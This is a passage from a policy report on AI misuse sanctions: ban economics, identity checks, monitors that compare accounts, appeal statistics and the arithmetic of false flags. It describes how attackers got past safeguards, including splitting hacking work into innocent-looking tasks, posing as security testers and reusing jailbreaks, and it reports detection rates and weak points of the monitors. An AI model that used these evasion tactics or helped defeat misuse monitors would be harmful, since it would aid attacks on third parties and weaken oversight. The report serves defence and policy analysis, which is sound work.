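
| Price of an account | Ban after 670 exchanges | Ban after 100 | Ban after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 0.04 cents | 0.26 cents | 2.6 cents |
| $5 | 0.75 cents | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| $50 | 7.5 cents | 50 cents | $5 |
| $300 | 45 cents | $3 | $30 |

A company that would pay ten cents for a good training example would hardly notice bans if each account cost $5 and lasted for 670 exchanges. If each account lasted for only ten, the company would have to give up or find another method.

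Catching an account after half as many exchanges has the same effect on this sum as doubling its price. Every new customer pays the higher price, whereas earlier detection mainly affects accounts that have aroused suspicion. But a provider that acts after ten exchanges has less evidence than one that waits for 670, so it will ban more innocent people.

The provider can also make bans more expensive for a reseller by closing its accounts all at once. A reseller that loses 20,000 accounts one at a time over several months can replace each from its stock. If the provider instead works out which accounts belong together and closes them all on the same day, the reseller has to buy 20,000 new ones at once, for $100,000 at $5 each, and its customers may lose service until it finds them. Vendors may not be able to supply so many at the usual price. The Cambridge researchers found that prices for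 verifying Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by 12% and 15% on average before national elections, probably because demand had risen.

While a provider waits to close a whole network at once, it keeps answering the network's requests, which would be too dangerous if one of the reseller's customers were asking how to make a weapon.

Some misusers pay nothing for an account because they steal it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who broke into companies and took the keys that connect those companies' software to AI services. They used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Price and identity checks on new customers cannot prevent this, because the account belongs to a genuine business that has already passed them. The provider needs to cancel the key and warn its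 owner, who is a victim and should not receive a strike.

### What a ban costs a lone novice

A person working alone cannot replace accounts as efficiently as a reseller. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating how much bans hinder such a person. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

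The paper's imaginary company temporarily suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it issues a warning and then bans the account. In the most serious cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The company also checks identities through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system, to make it hard for a banned user to open another account.

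To measure how well all this works, the company hires a red team, people whose job is to get past its safeguards. Real bans would waste much of the team's time and make the results erratic, so the company runs two separate tests:

- In the main test, the red team tries to get harmful requests answered. Nobody loses an account. Instead, the company tells the testers whenever it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to the time they have spent.
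- In the ban test, other testers try to get a new account past the identity checks. The time they need determines the size of the penalty. Experts adjust it for methods that the testers cannot legally use, such as buying stolen documents.

The company can then estimate how much longer a harmful project would take with the safeguards than without them. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests the novice gets answered, *Q* the number they could get answered per hour from a model with no safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the total hours they spend evading safeguards, including the time lost to bans. If *p* is the probability that the project succeeds after a given time, then

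*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but *E*(*r*) hours later. The safeguards reduce the risk because some people will give up before then. To find out how much they reduce it, the company combines this result with an estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying.

Suppose a company flags 60 of a novice's attempts before the novice gets everything they need. The company bans the account at every third flagged attempt, and the novice takes five hours to get back in. If the novice returns after each of the 20 bans, the bans add 100 hours to the project. Suppose also that the project would take 300 hours without bans, and that 20% of would-be attackers would spend 300 hours on it but only 12% would spend 400. The bans would then prevent two fifths of the projects that attackers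 would otherwise have completed.

The 100-hour estimate depends heavily on detection. If the company flagged only half of the 60 attempts, the novice would face ten bans and lose 50 hours. The estimate depends even more on the assumption that replacing each banned account takes five hours. A novice who could buy a ready-made account for $50 in ten minutes would lose little more than three hours over 20 bans and spend $1,000, well within the budget that Clymer and colleagues assume. A reseller's customer might lose no time at all, because the reseller would move their requests to another account.

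Testers should be free to look for sellers and resellers, as a real misuser would. Clymer and colleagues recommend giving red teams the same resources as misusers, including access to black markets. An evaluation that tested only whether someone could fool the identity check with their own documents would make bans look far more effective than they are.

Returning after a ban is likely to get harder each time. A novice may need an hour to open the first new account, using a spare phone number and a partner's payment card. By the fifth, the novice may have run out of relatives to ask and cards to use, and each further return could take days. A company should therefore measure how long it takes to return several times in succession. If it multiplied the time for one easy return by 20, it could greatly underestimate how long 20 returns would take.

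The model counts only time and leaves out fear of the police, which may deter a novice more than 100 hours of extra work would. It also assumes that people need many answers over days or weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a safety case is hard to justify when a few requests could cause serious harm, and they describe their model as simple, with highly uncertain inputs. The model is still more useful than a count of banned accounts, because it measures how much a ban interferes with what the misuser is trying to do.

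### Identity checks

Identity checks are the most direct way to carry a person's strikes over to a new account, but they are imperfect. DomainTools found a shop selling TikTok accounts that appeared to have already passed China's identity checks, so a buyer would be using another person's name.

Criminals can also steal the information needed to pass an identity check. Anthropic reports that a hacking group it links to Russian espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. An AI company that collected documents from all its users would create another target, and its records might connect people's names to private conversations about their health, marriages or legal troubles. A check would also shut out people without a suitable document and discourage those with good reason to fear their government.

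Making phone companies check identities spreads the burden differently. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. A verification cost about 49 times as much in Japan as in the UK, though the study does not separate the effect of the rules from that of SIM card prices. The rules may have little effect for an AI company that accepts phone numbers from every country, because a misuser in Tokyo can buy a number from whichever country is cheapest.

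It makes more sense to require identification only for the riskiest uses, as OpenAI does with Trusted Access for some security work. Anthropic took a similarly narrow approach after the February campaigns, tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types it said fraudsters exploited most often. Students and small companies then had to prove more about themselves, but ordinary users did not.

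### Payment checks

A payment card is a weaker form of identification that many customers already provide. A company can limit how many accounts use the same card and treat a card shared by many accounts as a sign that they are connected. Shared payment methods were among the clues that led Anthropic to conclude that DeepSeek's accounts were coordinated. The next group of copiers would have to obtain separate cards to avoid leaving this clue.

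A refundable deposit would raise the cost further. If every new account required a $20 deposit, which the provider kept after a ban for a serious violation, the operators of the February campaigns would have risked $480,000, or about three cents per exchange. Honest customers would eventually get their money back, unless they were wrongly banned and didn't win an appeal. The provider would profit from those mistakes unless it gave the forfeited deposits to someone else, such as a charity.

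Payment checks exclude people who have no bank card or cannot spare $20, and these people are more common in poorer countries and among the young. The checks would also make little difference to a well-funded AI company that is willing to buy subscriptions in bulk. Limits on sharing a subscription would probably help more against such a company, although teams that share one innocently would have to buy more subscriptions.

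### One credential for each person

A proof-of-personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not received another one, but it need not reveal who they are. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in an early proposal that bad behaviour online comes less from anonymity than from the ease of discarding an account. They suggested "pseudonym parties", where people would meet in person and each receive one virtual identity. All the parties could take place at the same time so that nobody could attend two.

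Such credentials would suit graduated sanctions because a provider could record a user's strikes without knowing the user's name. They would also make banned accounts harder for a reseller to replace. A vendor can use the same SIM card on hundreds of services and buy more cards when they stop working. But each person could supply only one credential, and a ban would make it worthless at that provider. A reseller that lost 20,000 accounts would have to find another 20,000 people willing to lend or sell their credentials.

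Many people might let someone else use their credential in exchange for a week's wages, particularly if they had no plans to use a chatbot. The system would also need an issuer that people trusted and a way to include those who cannot travel to a meeting or provide the other proof it requires. People who lost a credential would need a replacement, and fraudsters would claim to have lost theirs. A mistaken ban would also do more harm, because the innocent user could not start again. Providers would have to let strikes expire and take appeals seriously before they tied penalties to a credential that a banned user cannot replace.

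An anonymous credential could keep a banned user out, but it would not help once a company decided to call the police in a case like Tumbler Ridge, because the police would have to get a name or an address from somewhere else.

### Warnings shared between companies

Companies can also tell each other about the misusers they find. This should help against distillation because the same organisations seem to use several American models. According to CyberScoop, the US agencies alleged that DeepSeek had copied Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which belong to four different companies. A reseller's network that one of these companies identifies may still have working accounts at the other three.

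Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. According to Security Management, the White House promised in April to inform US companies about foreign distillation campaigns and help them coordinate. The agencies called for more sharing in September. Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would worry Chinese AI companies much. The advantage of sharing indicators may not last long either, because a reseller can change its network addresses and payment cards once it realises that companies are sharing them.

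Sharing the names of banned individuals could work better against a lone misuser, who cannot change identity so easily, but it would also be much more dangerous to innocent people. A translator whom one company wrongly banned for working on an extremist text might lose access to every major chatbot on the same day, without knowing why or where to appeal. The companies would also be exchanging conclusions drawn from private conversations. Because they are competitors, agreeing to refuse the same customers could raise questions under competition law.

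They could avoid much of this by sharing information about networks freely and information about individuals only in grave cases, such as a credible plan for violence. A company that receives a warning should check what the user has done on its own service before imposing a penalty, and should delete the warning after a set period if it finds nothing. The company that sent the warning should be obliged to correct it if the user appeals successfully.

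## Finding misuse spread across sessions and accounts

A provider can only issue strikes for violations it sees, and someone who divides a harmful project into many small requests may never send one that breaks a rule. A request to translate a letter is innocent in nearly every conversation, and it looks just as innocent when the letter is part of a fraud. The user combines the results only after taking them out of the service.

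A user whose misuse goes undetected because it is spread across sessions or accounts never gets even a first warning, however carefully the provider has designed the later penalties. The provider can look back through the history of a single account, but if the requests come from several, it first has to work out which accounts belong together. After banning someone, a provider knows whose return to look for, whereas in these cases it may not know that there is an offender at all.

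### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic discovered a hacking operation of this kind in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

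The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents without information about the wider purpose. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Real security testers say the same thing, so a provider cannot treat the claim as proof of innocence or guilt.

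The group's sustained activity, which peaked at several requests a second, eventually led to its detection. Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days working out the full extent of the operation. During that time, they banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Waiting to close all the accounts at once would have given the operators less warning, but they could then have gone on attacking real organisations for up to ten days. Anthropic did not use graduated sanctions because, by the time it could see a violation, the operators were already running an espionage campaign and a warning would have made no sense.

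Anthropic does not say how many accounts the group used or how it divided the work among them, so the case is better evidence about misuse spread over sessions than over accounts. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have noticed a much smaller operation. This matters more now because Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals.

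### How a monitor can compare accounts

Most automated monitors check one conversation at a time. They are getting more accurate, but that doesn't help them detect misuse spread across conversations that each contain nothing wrong. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in hacking-related conversations when set to flag at most 5% of harmless ones. A monitor that read only the text caught 72.7%.

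Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts while people are still using the model. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each new request together with the conversation so far and scores it from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for conversations with similar content. It then puts the conversation into the most similar existing group, whichever account it came from, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.
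3. Each group keeps a record of its most suspicious conversations. The system adds up the highest scores, and calls for a closer look if the total passes a threshold and enough of the conversations are at least somewhat suspicious. A high score for the new request alone can also trigger this.
4. A language model reads the new request alongside the group's most suspicious earlier conversations, and decides whether to allow or refuse it. Its instructions tell it to give more weight to evidence that recurs in different sessions than to repetition within one.

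Suppose the monitor refuses any single request that scores 0.8 or higher, and looks more closely at a group when its three highest scores add up to at least 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. A standard monitor would let all three through, but the scores add up to 1.6, so this one looks more closely at the group.

Grouping also saves time. If each embedding contains *d* numbers, comparing a new conversation with *N* earlier ones takes about *dN* multiplications, while comparing it with the averages of *M* groups takes about *dM*. With a million earlier conversations in 2,000 groups, that is 500 times fewer multiplications. The slow final step is rare, so about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

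Brown and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for both the first score and the final decision, so the improvement in their tests came from showing the model more conversations, not from using a more capable model. A provider could use a stronger model for the final step.

### What the monitor caught

For the tests, Brown and colleagues built AI agents that divided hacking exercises among several accounts. They hid 50 of these campaigns in ordinary traffic, mostly coding and web-browsing tasks, with either 10 or 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one. They compared their monitor with a standard one that judged each conversation separately:

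| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Compares accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Compares accounts, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

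The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to refuse more than twice as many innocent conversations to catch the same share of campaigns.

The new monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. In one comparison, the paper's measure of detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of this gain comes from catching more campaigns, because the researchers counted a missed campaign as detected at its end. An attacker who completes 25 harmful steps may already have done a good deal of damage.

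Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the gap at 100 to 1 is about 11 percentage points, much the same as at 10 to 1. But these figures come from settings with different rates of wrongful refusal, so they are a poor guide to the trend. A large provider might have thousands of ordinary conversations for every harmful one, a higher ratio than the tests covered.

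The false alarms could also be worse in practice. The harmful traffic consisted of exercises from hacking competitions, which people do to learn security work. The researchers treated these as forbidden for the experiment and say that this is not a recommendation. They also warn in their instructions to the model that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. Security professionals would probably be wrongly refused more often than people asking for ordinary coding help, whose requests made up much of the test traffic.

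The tests' biggest limitation for sanctions is how they define success. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. One refusal may be enough to interrupt an attack, but the tests do not measure how many of the attacker's accounts the monitor identified, or how many innocent accounts it grouped with them.

Some of the most useful findings came from six people who spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. In early versions, ambiguous conversations stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false alarms, much as strikes that never expire can count against people for old mistakes. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, because people reused variations of the same trick on different accounts. A banned user who repeats an old trick from a new account may therefore not look like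 a first offender, even if nothing else connects the two accounts.

### Adding up one user's conversations

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied the simpler case in which the provider knows that all the requests come from one user. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote difficult, harmful questions about biology and computer security and had AI models split them into innocent-looking parts. They then measured how well detectors could distinguish these parts from parts of similar but permissible questions.

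The researchers measured detection with AUC, as in the Wikipedia study of ban evasion. A standard detector that judged each request separately scored 0.60 on the divided questions, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

The researchers then gave the detectors a record of each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30 from a history of as many as 400. The small trained detector's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while a larger model's rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A history is therefore most useful to a model that can reason about how its parts fit together. Even with these records, the detectors raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's requests.

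In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) instead have experts list the components someone would need for a particular kind of harm, such as a phishing campaign. After each session, a model marks the components that the AI's answers have supplied, and the system flags the user when enough have accumulated. Repeated or unrelated requests don't add to the count.

In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet found 75.0% of the attackers, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. About 95% of the users Magnet flagged were attackers, but the test used a balanced mix of attackers and other users, and attackers are far rarer in real traffic. Magnet can also detect only the kinds of harm that experts have listed in advance.

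Both studies assume that a misuser uses only one account. Brown and Sabbaghi's team argue, correctly, that changing accounts costs money and may look suspicious, but accounts can be very cheap to buy in bulk. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that if a service cannot reliably link a persistent attacker's identities, it cannot dependably stop misuse split across them without refusing too many innocent requests.

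### Flags that come too early

A monitor can correctly identify a user's aim but flag the conversation too early or too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, collected about 6,200 AI-written transcripts of agents at work and marked the period in which a flag would be timely. That period begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a timely flag would fall between those messages.

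With false alarms limited to 10%, most of the monitors caught 78 to 96% of the harmful projects that a user had divided into parts. But their first flag came in the right period in only 14 to 50% of cases, and nearly all the other first flags came too early. Many of these early flags were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The transcripts cover single runs rather than many accounts, so they show that timing is difficult even when the monitor has access to the whole conversation.

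A provider could respond to an early flag with closer monitoring and further checks, and record a strike only once it can name the harmful project and point to steps that clearly advance it. A strike based on the early flag alone would punish someone for a project they had not yet carried out and might have abandoned.

Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the better monitors still flagged 28 to 48% of these. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. When a provider is deciding on a sanction, it is less clear that they are errors, since asking can be a violation even if the model refuses. The provider should at least record whether the user got what they asked for, because a refused attempt usually deserves a milder penalty than a successful one.

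### What a strike should attach to

Providers usually penalise accounts. Anthropic, for example, has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. That number could represent 832 people or far fewer. A provider could also count strikes against a single session, a person or a whole group of accounts:

| Unit | What the provider can catch | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly punish |
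|---|---|---|---|
| Session | A request that is harmful by itself | Repeat offending, and projects divided among sessions | Someone whose conversation the monitor misread |
| Account | Repeated violations, and projects that build up over time | A misuser with several accounts | People who share the account, or the owner of a stolen one |
| Person | One misuser with several accounts | Someone using other people's identities | Someone whom the provider mistakes for the misuser |
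| Group of accounts | Projects divided among accounts, and large networks | Related accounts that do not look related | Strangers who are doing similar, legitimate work |

Strikes that apply only within a session cannot lead to heavier sanctions later, because the next session starts with a clean record. Counting strikes by account is enough when a misuse project stays on one account, and the results for Magnet suggest that a provider can find many more such projects by looking at the account's whole history. When developers send safety identifiers to OpenAI, it can keep a similar count for each of their end users.

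Counting strikes by person would be fairest, but the provider usually doesn't know who its users are. It can always group users and count strikes against the group, but the people in a group may have nothing to do with each other.

Providers also have to decide how many violations to count when a project is split across many requests. If 40 innocent-looking requests add up to one phishing campaign, it would make more sense to count one violation than 40, since none of the requests broke a rule alone. The penalty should depend on how much harm the project could do, so a serious one may bring an immediate ban even if the account has no earlier strikes.

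A provider that has proved someone is running a hacking campaign has no reason to begin with a warning. Milder steps are useful earlier, while the provider is still unsure whether there is a campaign and who belongs to it. Penalties for misuse spread across sessions and accounts should therefore escalate as the evidence becomes stronger, and not only as offences add up.

### Why a suspicious group is not proof

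The cross-account monitor groups conversations by topic, not by who is behind them. If 100 students on a computer security course do the same exercise in the same week, their questions will be similar, somewhat suspicious and spread over 100 accounts. An attack split across accounts produces the same pattern, but the students may have only a teacher in common.

The test results confirm that turning these flags directly into strikes would be unsafe. With 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the stricter setting wrongly refused 1.47% of the ordinary ones. In Brown and colleagues' example of a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 ordinary ones, that rate would mean about 400 wrongful refusals. Even if the monitor refused all 272 harmful ones, about three in five refusals would be mistakes.

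If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rate would produce nearly 150 wrongful refusals for every harmful conversation. An innocent user can usually put up with a refused answer, but a strike would stay on their record, and regular users could collect several over a year.

A provider can use similarity to decide whom to investigate, but require other evidence before it punishes anyone. Suppose the monitor finds a suspicious group of 40 accounts. The provider could run extra checks on their requests about the relevant subject and ask a trained reviewer to look at the group. If the reviewer finds that 12 of the accounts share a payment card and are clearly working on the same attack, the provider can close those 12. It should then end the extra checks on the other 28 and leave no strike on their records.

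Neither the shared card nor the similar questions would be enough evidence alone, but innocent people are much less likely to share a card, work in step and each have a different part of the same attack. If the reviewer is still unsure about an account, a stricter filter on the subject for a week or two would do less harm than a suspension.

The provider may have to act faster if the group seems to be working on something that could kill many people. It could then refuse relevant requests from every account in the group at once, including the innocent ones, and investigate afterwards. Stopping such a project justifies refusing 28 students an answer for a day, but not banning them, which would add little protection once the provider had blocked the answers.

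Warnings are also harder to write when no single request broke a rule. Quoting one harmless question will baffle an innocent user, but explaining the whole pattern will show a real attacker which accounts the provider has connected. If only one account is involved, the provider could say that several recent conversations together appear to support a particular kind of harm, and invite the user to explain. If it suspects a network, it may have to close the accounts before sending any notice.

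### What the provider has to keep

Anthropic wants to store data long enough to compare interactions with one another. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough.

Finding misuse spread across sessions and accounts conflicts with zero data retention, under which a provider does not keep a business customer's requests and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention because their work is confidential. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required at least 30 days' storage. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected that this made the strongest models difficult to use with sensitive information.

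Anthropic still requires data retention by default. Its *Covered Models*, which includes the models released in November, says the company keeps conversations with its strongest models for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Eligible businesses can temporarily use Fable models without retention for their own internal work. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check those conversations, but the company has no stored history to search for patterns of misuse.

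The exception is meant to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic is introducing in phases. Customers will be able to keep the stored conversations in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software will search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. It will send any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them.

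This could work well when an employee misuses a company's account or a thief steals its credentials. A bank's security team can find out in minutes whether a suspicious request came from an authorised test, and an employee probably fears losing a job more than losing access to Claude. But if the customer is the misuser, Anthropic will have sent it the evidence. The arrangement therefore suits established businesses that Anthropic has good reason to trust.

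Anthropic does not explain whether its software will be able to compare one customer's stored conversations with another's. If it can't, a project divided between two customers will look like two smaller, less suspicious ones. A customer that stores its own data also gains some control over how well the monitoring works, so Anthropic would need to know if the records were incomplete.

OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It is meant to find patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the conversations. Customers can keep the data on their own systems or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customers hold.

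A narrow signal may justify an extra check, but it is a weak basis for a ban because OpenAI's staff could not read the conversations to see whether the signal was right. OpenAI would have to rely on the customer to confirm the misuse, or ask the customer for permission to look.

These arrangements keep an AI company's staff from reading employees' work, but software still has to scan it. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and a monitor that compares accounts has to examine those of many innocent people to find a few campaigns. Private users have no such contract to negotiate, and they may tell a chatbot far more personal things than a bank's employees do at work.

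A provider can reduce the intrusion by storing less. The monitor that compares accounts needs only each group's average and its most suspicious conversations, so the provider could delete most of the rest. Magnet requires even less, only a list of ticks for each user. But if the provider has deleted the conversation behind a tick, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model misread a harmless answer, and the user cannot prove that it did.

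## Wrongful bans, appeals and the law on suspensions

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic decided all appeals in the same half-year it received them, about 10.6% succeeded in the later period and 3.3% in the earlier one.

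### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

In both periods, only about 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the others were mistakes.

Appeals alone can't establish how many of Anthropic's bans in early 2026 were mistakes. If every wrongly banned user had appealed, and Anthropic had decided every appeal correctly, the 42,000 reversals would mean that about 0.4% of bans were mistakes. If the users who appealed were typical of everyone banned, the figure would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. Neither assumption is believable. A reseller with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal when it loses one, so innocent users are probably overrepresented among the appeals. But many innocent users will have opened another account or switched to a competitor instead of appealing, and reviewers can reject a good appeal.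 They can also restore an account out of leniency, in which case the ban was not a mistake.

Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons other than dangerous requests. It lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening the account from a country it does not serve, and violations of its terms of service. It does not publish the number of bans for each reason. Someone who opened an account in an unsupported country to practise French has harmed nobody, but the ban is correct under Anthropic's rules and an appeal should fail.

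*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, treated the figures as proof that appeals are almost useless and argued that most people who appealed must have been genuine heavy users. Some surely were, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so many users there could lose an appeal even if Anthropic had the facts right.

Between the two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A higher success rate for appeals can therefore mean that bans have become less accurate or that the appeals process has improved.

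Anthropic could estimate how many of its bans are wrongful by auditing a random sample of 2,000. Reviewers would decide each case afresh, without knowing the original reasoning. If they found 40 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. That would mean about 228,000 wrongful bans in six months, more than five times the number Anthropic reversed.

### OpenAI and Google publish less

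OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child safety reports but none for banned accounts or appeals. The company reports separately on its moderation in the European Union. Those figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI records warnings as suspensions of the service, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The suspension figures therefore include people who never lost access.

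EU law also requires companies to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that people typically review violations that can lead to account closure. It also said that a new version of its moderation classifier had improved by 42% on an internal test, but it gave no error rate for closed accounts.

Google is no more informative about Gemini. Its EU report for the first half of 2025 breaks down government orders by Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but has no column for Gemini.

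### How false flags add up

Without published error rates, outsiders can only work out what a given error rate would mean. Suppose a typical user has 500 sessions a year, a classifier wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent sessions, every flag becomes a strike without anyone checking it, and three strikes bring a ban. These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any company's system.

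The user can expect half a false flag a year. If the errors are random, the probability of three or more in a year is

1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>(1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%.

This may sound tolerable, but on a service with ten million such users, about 144,000 innocent people would reach three strikes in the first year. If strikes never expire, the problem also grows quickly:

| Time on the service | Strikes never expire | Each strike expires after 90 days |
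|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 years | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 years | 19.1% | 0.9% |

After three years, nearly one innocent user in five would have lost an account. If each strike expired after 90 days, the figure would stay below 1%, because three random errors rarely fall so close together. If the provider instead cleared all strikes every 90 days, the risk in the first year would drop to about 0.1%, since errors on either side of a reset would not count together.

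If strikes expire, a patient misuser could commit two violations every 90 days for years and never reach a third strike. Expiry also gives heavy users much less protection against accumulating false strikes. Someone who runs 5,000 sessions a year, which is easy with agents, would have an 88% chance of three false strikes within a year if strikes never expired, and still more than a 40% chance if they did.

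Checking flags before they become strikes is far more effective. If reviewers threw out nine in ten false flags, the ordinary user's risk of a wrongful ban in the first year would drop from 1.4% to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Cutting errors tenfold makes a wrongful ban roughly 700 times less likely because it requires three errors.

The same arithmetic applies to organisations, whose users' requests may all count towards one total. At this error rate, an app with 10,000 students who each have 50 sessions a year would collect about 500 false flags in that year. Any fixed limit on the number of flags would eventually penalise the app for having many users. A limit on the share of requests that raise flags would be fairer, although a reseller could stay below it by mixing its customers' misuse with enough harmless traffic.

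### What a second flag proves

A provider might reasonably think that one flag could be an error but two are good evidence. Suppose 5% of users are misusers, and the system flags each misuser in half of all months and each other user in 2% of months. (These numbers are assumptions too, and 5% is probably far too high for most services.) Before any flag, the odds that a user is a misuser are 1 to 19. Flags are 25 times as common among misusers, so one flagged month changes the odds to 25 to 19, a probability of 57%. If the errors are independent, a second flagged month multiplies the odds by 25 again, which raises the probability to 97%.

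Banning users who are 57% likely to be misusers would hit an innocent person more than four times in ten, but this would rarely happen if the likelihood were 97%. This is a strong argument for waiting for a second flag, at least when the possible harm is small.

But errors are often not independent. A security researcher who tests software for a living may set off the classifier this month for the same innocent reason as last month. The table keeps the 2% rate for innocent users overall and changes only how those false flags are spread among them:

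| Source of the false flags | Probability of misuse after one flagged month | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 57% | 97% |
| Half from security professionals flagged every second month, half random | 57% | 72% |
| All from people flagged every month | 57% | 40% |

In the last row, a second flag makes misuse *less* likely, because these innocent people raise flags more regularly than real misusers do. In the middle row, the security professionals and the misusers raise flags equally often, so the probability of misuse stays at about 72% however many more flags follow. Automatically counting flags will therefore never distinguish the two groups.

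After the first flag or two, the provider therefore needs evidence that does not come from the same classifier. It can ask what the user is working on, check whether they work for a security company, or look at what they did with the answers. If the evidence supports the user's explanation, the provider should record it on the account so that later flags for the same work do not start another count.

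The result also depends heavily on how rare misuse is. If only one user in 1,000 is a misuser and the errors are random, a user flagged in one month has only about a 2% chance of being a misuser. The chance rises to 38% after two flagged months and 94% after three. A three-strike rule copied from a service with many offenders might therefore still suit a service with few, but a two-strike rule would mostly ban innocent people.

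### Hidden restrictions

Critics of company penalties usually want companies to tell users about a penalty and the reason for it, keep the penalty proportionate, have a person review serious cases, and offer a real chance to appeal. In *Fair Moderation Process*, the law professor Martin Husovec (2024) agrees to a limited extent that these protections should be stronger for severe measures, such as closing an account, than for mild ones, such as labelling sensitive content. The protections do little for users who do not know they are restricted.

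When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited how well the model would help some users develop advanced language models. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, when the company's safeguards detected such work, they could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training that changed its behaviour. To the user, it would still look like the normal model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

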